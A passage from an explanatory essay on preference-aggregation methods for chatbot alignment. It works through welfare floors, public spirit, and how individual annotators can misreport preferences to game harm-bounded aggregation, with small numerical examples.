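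In the two-query example, C gets −1 at the utilitarian optimum. Setting a floor of −½ for everybody rules out that outcome and raises C's effective weight from ⅓ to ⅔. With C counted twice, the three preference vectors add up to zero, so going below C's floor no longer improves the weighted objective. Several impacts are then equally good, including the one where the chatbot is guarded about drugs and frank about politics. Mean welfare falls from ⅓ to ⅙. Each unit by which the developer raises C's floor lowers mean welfare by ⅓, the same amount as the extra weight on C.

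A floor of zero would leave nobody worse off than with a chatbot that flips coins. For A, B and C, the only impact that meets this floor is the coin flip itself. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a weaker constraint based on *public spirit*, under which people accept a personal loss if society gains enough. If $\gamma$ is the degree of public spirit, C accepts the optimum's loss of 1 for a mean gain of ⅓ when $(1-\gamma)\cdot 1\le\gamma\cdot\tfrac13$, or $\gamma\ge\tfrac34$.

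In the Community Alignment data, no annotator's welfare fell below the chosen floor, but mean welfare fell as the floors rose. A few annotators caused most of this drop. If one of them left the data set, that person's floor would disappear and everyone else would gain.

### Floors based on reports

Harm-bounded alignment isn't strategyproof in general, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't prove that it is. The developer can check a floor only against an agent's report, so agents can misreport to get more protection. In the example with a floor of −½, C can multiply the true vector by 1.5 and report $(-1.5,\,-4.5)$. The developer then keeps C's *reported* welfare at −½, which raises C's true welfare to −⅓ and lowers mean welfare from ⅙ to ⅑.

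A floor of zero is even easier to abuse. A single hostile account could report the exact opposite of the sum of everyone else's preferences, and the floor for that report would keep the others' total welfare from rising above zero, which is no better than a coin flip.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest setting each agent's floor at the welfare the agent would get from the random dictatorship. This doesn't help A, B and C, because any change from the equal-weight lottery that benefits one of them hurts another. But it solves the problem of the three agents on three subjects, who each get 1/18 from the lottery and would each get 3/18 if the chatbot were frank about everything. The floors allow that chatbot, and the developer will choose it if the agents report honestly.

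The first of these agents can still gain by exaggerating, for example by reporting $(3,3,-3)$ instead of $(1,1,-1)$. The reported total then favours guarded answers about medicine, which the other two agents don't want. Their floors bind, and their effective weights rise from ⅓ to ½ each. The chatbot is always frank about drugs and politics, and frank about medicine two thirds of the time. The liar gets 5/18 and the other two get 1/18 each, so the liar takes the entire improvement over the lottery, including part of what the others would have gained if everyone had been honest.

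Still, nobody ends up below the lottery in this case, and exaggeration alone can never put anyone there. The floor compares two impacts using the same report, so multiplying the report by a positive number doesn't change which impacts satisfy the floor. Lies that change an agent's votes are more dangerous because they change the lottery's result and therefore everybody's floor. Payments don't easily prevent such lies either. Sun and colleagues point out that their method needs an objective that adds up the groups' welfare, which excludes maximising the welfare of the worst-off group, another goal a developer can express with floors.

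A developer could also limit what people gain from lying by using the floor rule only some of the time. If a random draw picks the floor rule 10% of the time and the ordinary lottery otherwise, the three agents each expect 0.067 from honest reports instead of 0.056, and the exaggeration above adds only 0.011. Whether a gain of that size would tempt anyone depends on how hard it is to find a lie that works, and here the agent only has to triple every number in an honest report. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs also allows a small gain from lying.
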